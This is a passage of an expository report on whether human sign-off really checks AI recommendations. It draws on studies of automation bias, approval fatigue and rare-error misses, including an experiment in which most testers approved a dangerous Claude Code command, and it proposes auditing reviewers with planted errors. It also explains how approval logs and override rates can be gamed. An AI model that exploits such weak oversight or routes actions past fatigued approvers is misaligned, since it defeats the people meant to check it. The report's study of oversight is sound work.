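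Unlike the radiologists, the staff had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had grounds for an opinion of their own. The benefits agency could give its approvers similar grounds by letting them phone claimants.

Pathologists also did well in a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), where they examined lung tissue with and without AI. The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, or 2.3%, which is close to the 2% assumed for the benefits agency. Under their strict definition of harm, the researchers counted only 12 observations in which adopting a wrong prediction harmed a pathologist's reading. This count presumably leaves out cases where the pathologist accepted a wrong prediction but would have made the same mistake alone, so it doesn't show that pathologists caught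 the other 90%. Even so, 12 in 120 is much better than the mammography results.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands in which participants made decisions about teachers' contracts using a prediction from either an algorithm or a human expert. None of the experiments found evidence that participants followed the algorithm more than the expert. The first had 605 participants, and the two later ones were larger.

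In the second experiment, with 904 participants, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group. This is selective adherence, which means following advice when it suits what you already believe. The pattern didn't appear in the third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants. The researchers suggest that the civil servants had become more alert to discrimination because a scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the Dutch childcare benefits system had just broken.

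These results are compatible with approvers catching few errors. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc measured whether people trust an algorithm more than a human expert, so a civil servant who accepts wrong advice from both shows no automation bias by that measure. For someone drafting review rules, how many wrong recommendations approvers sign matters more than whether they trust algorithms more than experts.

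Selective adherence would still be a serious problem for the benefits agency. If approvers distrusted claimants from one neighbourhood, they might catch every mistaken payment to them but few mistaken refusals. The overall catch rate could look acceptable even if most of the missed mistakes affected those claimants.

### Whether people and AI do better together

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved choosing between given options, as an approver does.

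The average combines cases with opposite results. When people were better than the AI, combining the two improved on both, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone. People apparently weren't good enough at telling which of the AI's answers to reject.

The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so few of them involved modern language models. Later trials with doctors haven't clearly produced different results. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) randomly gave some of 50 doctors access to GPT-4, while the others had only conventional resources. Access didn't significantly improve the doctors' reasoning, but GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

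Newer trials found more benefit. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a 2025 trial in which doctors using GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer. It also covers a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, in which doctors diagnosed better with AI than with conventional resources. Doctors with AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

Dismissing the benefits agency's approvers could be justified if they introduce at least as many mistakes as they prevent. The agency's system makes 240 mistakes a week. If the approvers catch half, they prevent 120. But they also see 11,760 right recommendations, and if they wrongly reject just over 1% of these, they introduce as many mistakes as they prevent. With a more accurate system, an even lower rate of wrong rejections would cancel out the benefit of the mistakes they catch.

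This calculation treats all mistakes as equal, but if an approver overturns a correct refusal, the agency pays someone a little too much, while if she accepts a wrong one, a family may lose its home. She may therefore be worth having even if she slightly increases the total number of mistakes. The experiments also measured average accuracy, whereas a safeguard may exist mainly for the rare case in which the system fails badly. These points don't support an agency's claim to be exempt from review, because that claim depends on its approvers actually stopping wrong decisions.

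### What raises or lowers the catch rate

A drafter who wants a rough figure can apply some of these results to the second agency's 240 wrong recommendations. The catch rate in the table is the share of people who reached the right answer despite wrong advice. This slightly understates the rate for the doctors, who could reject a wrong diagnosis and choose another wrong one, but it fits a decision with only two options, to pay or refuse.

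| People who received wrong advice | Share who still got it right | Wrong decisions a week at the agency |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced radiologists | 19.8% | 192 |
| Doctors using CORA | 33.7% | 159 |
| Very experienced radiologists | 45.5% | 131 |
| AI-trained doctors in Pakistan (rough estimate) | 61.7% | 92 |

The tasks differ too much to average these figures, and a figure for the pathologists might have been better. But these figures don't justify assuming a catch rate near 100% just because the approvers are qualified and have enough time. With 240 wrong recommendations a week, approvers would still accept more than 4,700 a year even at the best catch rate in the table.

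Approvers with more expertise in the subject catch more wrong advice. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, the very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* found an even stronger effect of training among 20 residents who judged written breast-imaging cases. The odds of automation bias were about 91% lower at the higher level of training, though the exact size isn't reliable with so few people. It's less clear whether a course on AI helps. The doctors in Pakistan had taken one and still made mistakes, but there was no untrained group to compare them with.

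Information that the system didn't use also seems to help, as it probably did for the staff in Allegheny County. But comparing the studies provides at most weak evidence for this, since no experiment cited here varied the extra information while keeping everything else the same.

People catch more errors when the errors are easier to see. CORA's wrong answers rarely fooled doctors who saw that the sources didn't support them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a 2026 trial with 72 AI-trained doctors, in which researchers again put deliberate errors into three of six recommendations, this time from ChatGPT-5.1. Doctors who also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a warning light for each case scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations. The light was based on ratings from three other language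 models, so it could help only with mistakes those models didn't share.

An explanation from the system itself is less dependable. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect. An approver may learn from an explanation why the system reached its answer, but not that the savings account belongs to someone else.

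The evidence is weakest on whether approvers should form a view before they see the recommendation. The doctors using CORA had all recorded an answer first, which ought to reduce anchoring by giving them their own starting point, but they still abandoned 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted. Everett and colleagues compared doctors who saw the AI's opinion before forming their own with doctors who saw it afterward. Both groups did better than with conventional resources, but neither showed a clear advantage over the AI alone.

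Having approvers answer before they see the AI's advice probably helps only to the extent that they have examined the case. An approver who has read the bank statement and written "pay" knows why she disagrees when the system refuses payment. If she wrote "pay" after glancing at the first page, she has little reason to trust her own answer over the system's.

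## Estimating how approval weakens with repetition

In most of the experiments on wrong advice, doctors judged between 6 and 50 cases each. At the benefits agency with a hundred approvers, each approver judges 120 files a week, or about 6,000 a year. If 2% of the recommendations are wrong, she sees two or three bad ones a week. Even if she catches most of them at first, she may catch fewer over time because of approval fatigue.

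### How saying yes becomes a habit

Approval fatigue differs from automation bias, although both can lead an approver to sign off on a wrong recommendation. Automation bias comes from relying on the machine's advice, so it can affect even the first file an approver reviews. Approval fatigue develops over a long run of requests, and could do so even if junior colleagues wrote the recommendations. An agency could estimate the two separately by giving approvers a wrong recommendation either at the start of a shift or near the end. That day's repetition can't explain misses at the start, but it probably explains any extra misses near the end. This method can't fully separate the two effects, because a long run of good recommendations also gives an approver more reason to trust the next one.

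The reviewer mostly learns from experience to approve. If she signed all 120 of a week's files unread, she would be correct on about 118 of them, and she might never hear about the other two, because a claimant may appeal months later or not at all. If she rejects a recommendation, she may have to justify herself immediately, and sometimes she is wrong.

Careful reading also takes many hours for each mistake found. If she spends 15 minutes on each file and one recommendation in 50 is wrong, she reads for 12.5 hours per mistake, even if she never misses one. If a software update cut the error rate to 0.2%, she would have to read for 125 hours, which is more than four of her 30-hour weeks. More accurate software therefore gives her less reason to read the next file, although each remaining mistake may do as much harm as before.

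People who approve requests in between other work are also interrupted by them. A manager who stops writing a budget to approve a dismissal loses time and her train of thought, and she can return to the budget fastest by clicking yes.

Doctors call a similar problem alert fatigue. If prescribing software keeps warning them about drug interactions that don't matter for the patient, they may start to dismiss the warnings unread. Computer users can do the same with security warnings. Psychologists call this weakening response to a repeated signal habituation. Approvers may have a harder task, because an approval request can look the same whether the recommendation is good or bad, while a warning at least signals that something could be wrong.

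### Why people miss rare errors

Even an approver who isn't tired may miss errors because they are rare. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for objects such as tools in cluttered pictures. They were much more likely to miss an object when few pictures contained one. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested whether radiologists in their normal work also miss more cancers when cancer is rare. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms, 50 of which showed cancer, to the workload of 14 radiologists at a hospital. Even then, only about 1% of the mammograms the radiologists read showed cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the 50 added cancers. Nine months later, six of them read the same 100 mammograms in about three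 hours, so half of the cases they read showed cancer. This time they missed 12%. All six found seven of the 15 cancers that the group had missed in the clinic.

Cancer was more common in the second round, but the radiologists also knew they were in a study and that their answers affected no patient. They would presumably try harder when they believed the patients were real, so motivation probably doesn't explain why they missed more cancers in the clinic. They also raised somewhat fewer false alarms in the clinic (20% compared with 27%), though that difference could be due to chance. Evans and colleagues suggest that people become more reluctant to report something when it is rare, which is sensible in most of life but leads to missed cancers in screening.

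This suggests that the experiments on wrong advice overstate how many errors approvers would catch in a real queue. In most of them, wrong advice was far more common than at the agency, where it appears in one file in 50. If rarity raised the approvers' miss rate from 12% to 30%, the agency would issue 72 wrong decisions a week instead of 29. These figures only illustrate the possible size of the effect, because searching an image for a tumour is a different task from checking the reasoning in a file.

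An approver may also learn to spot the system's common mistakes but still miss the rare ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items in luggage. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Suppose the agency's system confuses a claimant with a relative of the same name in 12 of its 12,000 weekly files, or 0.1%. Each of the hundred approvers would see such a file about once every eight weeks.

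Mind wandering may explain much of why people miss rare targets. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a T among Ls. The T appeared in half of the displays for some participants and in a tenth for the others. After a quarter of the searches, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task. People missed the T more often when it was rare, and in most of the analyses mind wandering was the main reason. Dewis and colleagues don't claim that it explains the whole effect, partly because two decades of earlier research point to other causes.

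When participants' minds had wandered, they also took slightly longer to conclude, correctly, that a display contained no T. An auditor therefore can't assume that an approver who took longer was paying attention.

*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* describes the effect as stubborn and notes that it affects airport screeners as well as drivers, who notice fewer road hazards when hazards are rare.

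### One dangerous command among many harmless ones

The AI company Anthropic has measured how people approve an AI system's actions, though it had a commercial interest in the result. Its product Claude Code writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer. In manual mode, it asks the developer for permission before running a command or changing a file.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers recruited by a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran either way.

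Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the dangerous command. Anthropic ran the same commands through a classifier, an AI model that screens for actions that are too risky, and it blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so 110 dangerous commands got past both.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed the same.

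Approval fatigue may explain only part of this decline, because each tester saw only one dangerous command and the figures therefore compare different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when each tester saw the command. If people who click quickly got through more prompts, they would make up more of the late cases, and part of the decline would reflect their habits rather than fatigue.

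Repetition within a session also explains little of the overall failure. If all the testers had refused the command at the early rate of 17%, about 179 would have stopped it instead of 143, and the other 874 would still have approved it. Some may have brought the habit of clicking yes from their ordinary work. Others may not have understood the command, or may have assumed it could do no harm in a test environment.

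### How developers answer permission requests at work

Data from Claude Code's users are consistent with this pattern. They approve 97% of permission prompts, and an earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. A high approval rate proves little on its own, but users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently do object to some requests. The gap between the 3% and 39% rejection rates still doesn't measure lost attention, since a developer may reject a safe plan because she prefers a different design.

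Many users have reduced how often Claude Code prompts them for approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing certain shell commands without a prompt, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission prompts.

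The 97% figure therefore covers only the prompts that users still see. Anyone drafting a review rule should decide whether a standing permission counts as human approval of every later action it allows. If it does, a manager at the benefits agency could approve thousands of future renewals with one click, and the log could record each one as human-approved.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model rated how harmful the actions were and how explicitly the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But the sessions were not randomly assigned to the two methods. A developer working on an important database may prefer to approve each command herself, so the manual sessions may have been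 riskier from the start.

### How far to trust the experiment

Anthropic used these results to justify making the classifier the default for new sessions on several of its plans from 14 August 2026. The company had a reason to want manual approval to look bad, and it published few of the details outsiders would need to check the comparison. Its article doesn't list the dangerous commands, so readers can't judge how obvious the danger was. It also doesn't say how many harmless commands the testers refused.

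With 1,053 testers, chance could easily shift the 13.6% by about two percentage points, but the test conditions could matter much more. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had no files of their own to lose. A developer whose database was at risk might read more carefully, but might also be in more of a hurry.

Willison (2026), who blogs about software and AI, readily accepts that people who must constantly approve actions stop doing it safely. He points out that the classifier missed 11% of the dangerous commands. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims, but his main doubts concern deliberate attacks, which this experiment didn't test.

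Anthropic's earlier article says that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully examines every action, and both of its articles still recommend human review for high-stakes infrastructure. The experiment therefore measures how people answer a stream of prompts in practice, and gives little indication of how well they could review a command with their full attention.

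### What applies to officials and managers

The 13.6% shouldn't go into an estimate for the benefits agency, because its approvers review files as their main job, while the testers answered prompts in the middle of a coding task. The estimate also shouldn't assume that an approver's attention collapses at the fiftieth file, since the time it takes to get there varies widely. At 90 seconds a file, 50 files take 75 minutes. At 15 minutes a file, they take 12.5 hours, spread over more than two working days.

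The agency has the conditions that produce this habit, since nearly all requests are harmless, approving is the quickest response, and approvers seldom hear about their mistakes. Managers who approve requests between meetings are probably closer to the developers, because each request also interrupts their other work. Trained staff whose main job is to check cases are probably more like the radiologists than the testers. The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, which is serious but far below the 86% of dangerous commands that the testers approved.

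### What happened when the work doubled

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a software company to show how review changed as the amount of work grew. The study followed 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double completed code changes per engineer within a year. Developers submit each change as a "pull request", which a colleague can review before it becomes part of the product.

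By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load per reviewer had doubled. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. For every 100 pull requests at the start, these figures imply roughly the following:

| | Early 2025 | April 2026 |
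|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and commented | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Naito's inequality predicts this if reviewers had a fixed amount of time for close examination. An approval without comment doesn't prove that nobody read the code, because a sound change may need no comment. But the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so one might have expected reviewers to find more to comment on.

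Fatigue isn't the only possible cause. The share of pull requests that received an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%, and late in the period the company began approving some changes automatically. The company's reviewers also still scrutinized AI-written code. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, and adjusted for size, those with the company's AI label received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from first review to completion.

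*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* examines software projects at 224 organisations. For pull requests with no detectable use of AI, the share that another person formally reviewed stayed at about 80% from early 2024 to June 2026, but the number of human comments per thousand lines of code fell to 46% of its earlier level. For pull requests that used AI, it fell to 36%. Some of this decline may be harmless, for example if AI tools now fix small faults that reviewers used to mention.

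The company that He and colleagues studied saw no obvious drop in quality. The share of pull requests that were reverts, which undo a change already in the product, stayed flat or fell slightly. Developers opened more bug fixes in the two weeks after an AI-written change, but the number of new features they opened rose by about as much, so they seem to have been busier in general.

People who think human review is overrated can fairly cite this result. The reviews that were dropped may have been catching few serious faults, or the AI reviewers may have caught those faults instead. But a revert happens only if someone notices a fault and chooses to undo the change rather than patch it. He and colleagues warn that their measures miss undetected defects, incidents and code that will be hard to maintain. They conclude only that they saw no sign of a sudden drop in quality.

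The benefits agency's closest equivalent to a revert is a successful appeal, which is probably an even weaker signal. Customers often notice when software stops working and complain. A claimant wrongly refused a benefit may not realise the decision was a mistake, and one who receives too much has little reason to report it. If the agency's approvers stopped reading the files, the number of successful appeals might not change for months.

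## Testing the sign-off with approval records and planted errors

An auditor can check the benefits agency's approval log straight away, without waiting for appeals. The obvious figure to take from it is the override rate, the share of AI recommendations that approvers reject or change. This is at least better than asking the agency whether it checks, because an agency whose approvers spent five seconds on each file could truthfully say yes. In UK government research cited in the ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its output, and only 2% reported no oversight at all.

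### Three systems that staff rarely overruled

When a woman in Spain reports violence by a partner or former partner, police answer a questionnaire about her case in a system called VioGén, which rates the risk that he will attack her again. The rating guides her protection: at the lowest levels officers occasionally check on her discreetly, and at the highest they give her an alarm button, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence*. Officers can raise the rating by hand, but Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) reports that they leave it unchanged 95% of the time.

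The 95% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, took it from a 2014 study, and The Markup's *Police Are Looking to Algorithms to Predict Domestic Violence* (2022) notes that the audit relied on limited data. Eticas also writes at one point that 95% of *officers* left the rating unchanged, which would be a different finding, because an officer who changed even one rating in a hundred would fall outside that 95%. AlgorithmWatch describes the 95% as a share of cases, which seems more likely. If officers can only raise a rating, the log also won't show how often they thought one was too high.

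VioGén is also a real example of the loophole in the benefits agency's rule. Since 2015 Spanish law has required public bodies to put their automated acts under oversight, including audits, but only for fully automated systems. VioGén is exempt because an officer can change its rating. Eticas argues that the law should require independent audits of such systems too. In August 2024 the government was still refusing to open the algorithm to outside audit and had released no comprehensive data on how well it works, according to The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024).

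Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate, among other things, the risk that an inmate will reoffend, and staff consult it on parole and temporary leave. About a hundred employees serve as validators and can accept the tool's risk level or choose another. In AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*, a Catalan official estimates in an interview that the validators' risk level matches the tool's "in 95% of cases, if not more", but the article cites no log to support this.

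Even an exact figure would cover only the assessments that staff carried out. Of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents in Catalan prisons between 2017 and 2022, 79% had no valid risk assessment at the time, according to Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had* (2025). Staff had either never done one or let it expire after six months.

RisCanvi has had more outside scrutiny than VioGén. Euronews (2024) reports that the audit firm Dribia, which had access to the justice ministry's data for 2015 to 2020, found no "serious discriminatory biases" by age, gender or nationality. But Dribia found that the tool failed to detect that inmates under 30 who had been violent in prison were likely to reoffend. The Catalan government planned to update the algorithm in 2025.

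Poland has the best figures, because its software counted every change. From 2014, job centres used a scoring system to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. About a third were in the lowest profile and could get very little. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska cite ministry data in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* showing that counsellors changed only 0.58% of profiles, although 49.3% of counsellors had changed at least one. Staff feared punishment for corrections, as noted earlier, and had to type a justification for each change. Interviews lasted 5.2 minutes on average in December 2014.

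Yet the 0.58% understates how much people influenced the results. The software filled in eight of the 24 answers from existing records, and counsellors chose the other 16 from fixed lists. The list of obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness, so counsellors ticked something else, such as "health restrictions" or "too much competition". In one office, counsellors made sure a homeless person ended up in the lowest profile whatever the score. Choosing an answer didn't count as an override, even if the choice decided the profile.

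Job centres also used the same software in very different ways, which a national override rate does not show. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, staff in many areas effectively left the decision to the computer, while staff elsewhere treated its score as one part of a broader assessment. *How Context Matters*, a study of frontline staff who used the system, finds that policy, organisation, professionalism and technology all shaped their oversight.

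Poland's Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory. In June 2018 the Polish Constitutional Tribunal struck down the provision that had let the government, instead of parliament, decide what data the system used, but upheld the lack of a separate appeal against a profile (*The management of assistance intended for the unemployed*). Job centres stopped using the system in 2019, according to GISWatch.

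### Two teams with the same approval rate

People should usually agree with a good tool, so these figures don't show that the staff who used these systems were only signing. In the experiments in *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022), which used a machine-learning version of RisCanvi under a changed name, people predicted reoffending more accurately with the algorithm's support than without it. A validator who often agrees with RisCanvi may have good reason to.

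An auditor also can't easily tell from later outcomes whether validators were right to approve a rating. An inmate can be far riskier than average and still probably not reoffend, so a high rating may have been reasonable for someone who then stayed out of trouble. On data from a 2014 official report, more than four in five of RisCanvi's predictions of reoffending were wrong, but that alone doesn't show that validators were wrong to agree with nearly all its ratings. The benefits agency is easier to audit because its rules and the evidence in the file usually determine whether a recommendation is right.

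Of the agency's 12,000 recommendations a week, 240 are wrong. A perfect team of approvers overrides only those 240. A poor team also overrides 240, but only 36 of them are wrong and the other 204 are sound.

| | Perfect team | Poor team |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 240 | 36 |
| Wrong recommendations approved | 0 | 204 |
| Sound recommendations overridden | 0 | 204 |
| Sound recommendations approved | 11,760 | 11,556 |
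| Approval rate | 98% | 98% |
| Catch rate | 100% | 15% |

Both logs show 240 overrides. The poor team leaves 204 mistakes in place and adds 204 of its own, for a total of 408, so claimants would get fewer wrong decisions if the agency approved everything automatically.

The override rate does set a ceiling on the catch rate, because approvers can't have corrected more mistakes than they made overrides:

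catch rate ≤ number of overrides ÷ number of wrong recommendations

If the agency's approvers override 24 recommendations a week and 240 are wrong, they catch at most 10% of the mistakes. If 5% of the Polish profiles were wrong, the recorded changes corrected at most 12% of those. An auditor with a fair idea of how many mistakes there are can therefore use a log to prove that approvers miss most of them, but the log can't be used to prove that approvers catch mistakes.

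The auditor can learn a little more by having an experienced caseworker check a sample of overrides. Of 40 overrides by the poor team, only about six would be justified, compared with all 40 for the perfect team. But a third team that overrode only the five most obvious mistakes a week would also pass this check, despite a catch rate of 2%. To estimate the catch rate, the auditor needs wrong recommendations that approvers have already handled, including the ones they signed.

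### How to plant an error

Finding wrong recommendations in the ordinary queue is slow. If 2% are wrong, finding 60 of them means re-examining about 3,000 files, which takes 750 hours at 15 minutes a file. It is usually faster to plant errors, which are deliberately wrong recommendations that the auditor puts in the queue, with safeguards so that nobody carries them out. Kasneci and Kasneci propose the detection rate for planted errors as one indicator of real oversight, but they did not test it in their paper. Evans and colleagues used a similar method when they slipped mammograms into radiologists' normal work, as did Anthropic with its dangerous commands.

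The auditor should start with real mistakes the system has made, which can be found in successful appeals, complaints and corrections by approvers. One planted file might repeat the case of the claimant whose father has the same name and a large savings account. Another might leave out a disability supplement, because incomplete recommendations count as wrong too. The mix of planted errors should roughly match the mix of real ones, both in kind and in how hard they are to spot.

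Each planted file also needs a right answer that a careful approver could reach. Two experienced caseworkers should examine it separately, without knowing what the auditor changed, and the auditor should use it only if both reject the recommendation. If either would have signed it, an approver who signs it may simply hold a reasonable view.

A planted file has to look like the others, so the invented claimant needs a plausible history, consistent documents and an ordinary reference number. The auditor should spread the files at random over approvers and times of day. People find more errors when errors are common, so planted errors should be rare. Sixty over four weeks make up about one file in 800, alongside 960 real mistakes, so they barely change how often approvers encounter a mistake. It seems fair to tell approvers that the agency runs such tests, as long as they don't know when.

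The safeguards must prevent harm even if every approver misses the planted errors. Invented claimants are safest, since no real person can lose money. If the auditor alters a copy of a real file instead, the real claim should go through separately and on time. In both cases, the payment system, or whatever carries out the decision, must block the planted files using a list that approvers can't see. The auditor should try the block on a few files before the test begins. Afterwards, someone should remove the planted files from the agency's statistics, including the count for the review rule.

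The auditor should write down the scoring rules before seeing any results. An approver who rejects the file because of the father's bank account has caught the error. One who asks the claimant for more documents may have caught it or may be putting off the decision, so the auditor has to decide how to score that request. The test should also include files known to be sound. Without them, an approver who rejected everything would get a perfect score.

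### Calculating the interval

Suppose the agency's ten approvers catch nine of 60 planted errors. Their observed catch rate is 9 ÷ 60, or 15%, but with another 60 errors they might have caught six or 13. A 95% confidence interval shows how much uncertainty comes from chance. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, works well with small samples:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

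Here p is the observed rate (0.15), n is the number of planted errors (60), and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval runs from about 8% to 26%. If the planted errors resemble the real ones, the approvers catch between 19 and 63 of the 240 wrong recommendations each week and sign at least 177, so 60 files are enough to show that this approval step doesn't work.

It takes more planted errors to show that a sign-off works than to show that it doesn't. Suppose the rule exempts agencies whose reviewers catch at least 80% of planted errors, and one agency's reviewers catch 51 of 60, or 85%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 92%, so the true rate may well be below 80%. If they caught 255 of 300, also 85%, the interval would narrow to between 81% and 89%. A drafter who puts the burden of proof on the agency should require the lower end of the interval to be at least 80%, although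 an honest agency will then need a few hundred planted errors to qualify.

The interval is far too wide for judging individuals. With 60 errors and ten approvers, each approver gets six. Someone who catches three of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from 19% to 81%, so it would be unfair to discipline her for the three misses. The formula also applies only if each file is an independent trial. If all 60 errors were variations on the same-name mistake, or if one approver got half of them, the real uncertainty would be larger than calculated.

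### What airports do

Airport security has used this method, called threat image projection, for more than twenty years. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener then sees a message that the threat was fictional if she stopped the bag, or that she missed one if she let it pass. Missing a fictional threat endangers nobody, and managers can add up the results over months.

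The precedent shows that an organisation can routinely test its staff during real work, and that staff can accept this as part of the job. The method also has known weaknesses. Screeners may come to recognise pictures they have seen before, so the collection has to be large and change often. An inserted picture may not look quite like a real object in a packed bag. The software also tests only how well screeners read images, not whether a colleague searching the bag by hand would find a weapon, because the bag doesn't contain one. To test the hand search, airports need undercover testers who carry dummy weapons through the checkpoint.

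Real bombs are so rare that most screeners will never see one. The fictional ones give screeners something to find, which probably keeps them more alert, so the measured detection rate applies only to an airport that runs the test. Similarly, a benefits agency that planted errors for one month a year couldn't assume that its approvers did equally well in the other eleven.

The test would also be harder for the agency to build. Software can instantly insert a picture that is clearly a gun, but a wrong benefit recommendation has to be wrong on the evidence, and somebody must make the application, the bank statement and the earlier letters consistent with one another. The agency should probably also withhold the immediate message about a missed planted error, at least while it is measuring, because the approver might warn the person at the next desk.

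### When planted errors mislead

The most serious problem with planted errors is that they may be easier or harder to notice than real ones. Suppose 20% of the system's real mistakes are obvious and 80% are subtle, and approvers catch 90% of the obvious ones but only 10% of the subtle ones. Their real catch rate is 26%. If half of the planted errors are obvious, the measured rate will be about 50%, nearly double. Planting 600 errors instead of 60 would reduce the random error in that estimate but would not bring it closer to 26%.

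If the auditor reports the results separately for each kind of error, she can weight them by how common each kind is in practice. She still can't plant mistakes that nobody has discovered. If the system undervalues income from seasonal work and no claimant has ever appealed, the error won't be in her collection. A software update can also replace old mistakes with new ones, so that the test measures how well approvers catch errors the system no longer makes.

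An agency that designs its own test has an incentive to choose easy errors. It may also do so unintentionally, because its managers can only remember mistakes that somebody noticed. An outside auditor should therefore choose the errors, and caseworkers should advise on whether they are realistic.

Staff can also learn to recognize planted files, for example if invented claimants never phone or their files always arrive on a Tuesday. After the test, the auditor can show a few approvers a mixture of planted and ordinary files and ask them to guess which is which. If they guess much better than chance, the measured catch rate is probably too high. Managers who know the test dates are a bigger risk, because they can bring in extra staff or relax quotas for those weeks. The auditor can check for this by comparing staffing and time per file during the test with the weeks before and after.

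### Other evidence, and how to fake it

Planted errors can mislead, so the auditor should compare the result with other signs of review. The time spent on each file is the easiest to collect, but the average can mislead too. An approver who spends five seconds on each of 99 files and leaves the hundredth open for two hours and 22 minutes averages about 90 seconds a file. The auditor should look at the whole spread of times, and at whether difficult files take longer than simple ones. Even then, if the software keeps each file open for a minimum period, the times will look respectable for an approver who isn't reading.

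Written reasons are more informative when approvers have to give them for agreeing as well as for disagreeing. Kasneci and Kasneci want reviewers to justify decisions in their own words. An auditor can test such reasons by removing the names and asking a colleague to match each reason to one of five files. "Evidence considered, recommendation appropriate" would fit all five. But software can write a reason that fits only one file, so a short conversation about a recent case, with the file closed, would better show whether the approver knew the case.

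Differences between approvers' override rates can show that something is wrong even when nobody knows the right answers. If the agency assigns its files at random, each of the ten approvers gets a similar mix of 1,200 files a week. With an override rate of 2%, chance alone would put most of them between about 14 and 34 overrides a week. If one approver has two and another has 90, they can't both be applying the same standard. In Poland, about half of the counsellors had never changed a profile, which would have been a reason to look more closely, although they may have had different kinds of clients. Similar override rates don't show that approvers are reviewing the files, because ten approvers who never read anything would also have similar rates.

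Override figures are particularly easy to fake. Suppose a regulator announces that it will question any override rate below 2%. A manager might tell each approver to change 24 files a week, and the approvers could meet the quota by moving a payment date by a day or rounding an allowance to the nearest euro. The log would then show 240 overrides a week, the same as the perfect team's, even though these approvers had a catch rate of zero. The auditor can guard against this by counting only overrides that change what the claimant receives by a meaningful amount, and checking a sample of those. Setting no target for the override rate would be better still, since the right rate depends on how often the system is wrong.

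Blind second review is the best complement to planted errors because it uses real files. An experienced caseworker decides a random sample without seeing the system's recommendation or the approver's decision, and a third person settles any disagreement. This can uncover kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to plant. It also gives a rough estimate of the error rate, which is needed to calculate the ceiling on the catch rate. If a review of 300 files, which takes 75 hours, finds six wrong recommendations, the estimated error rate is 2%, with an interval from about 0.9% to 4.3%. Six mistakes are too few to estimate the approvers' catch rate well, but if the approvers signed all six, that would be evidence against an agency's claim of a high catch rate.

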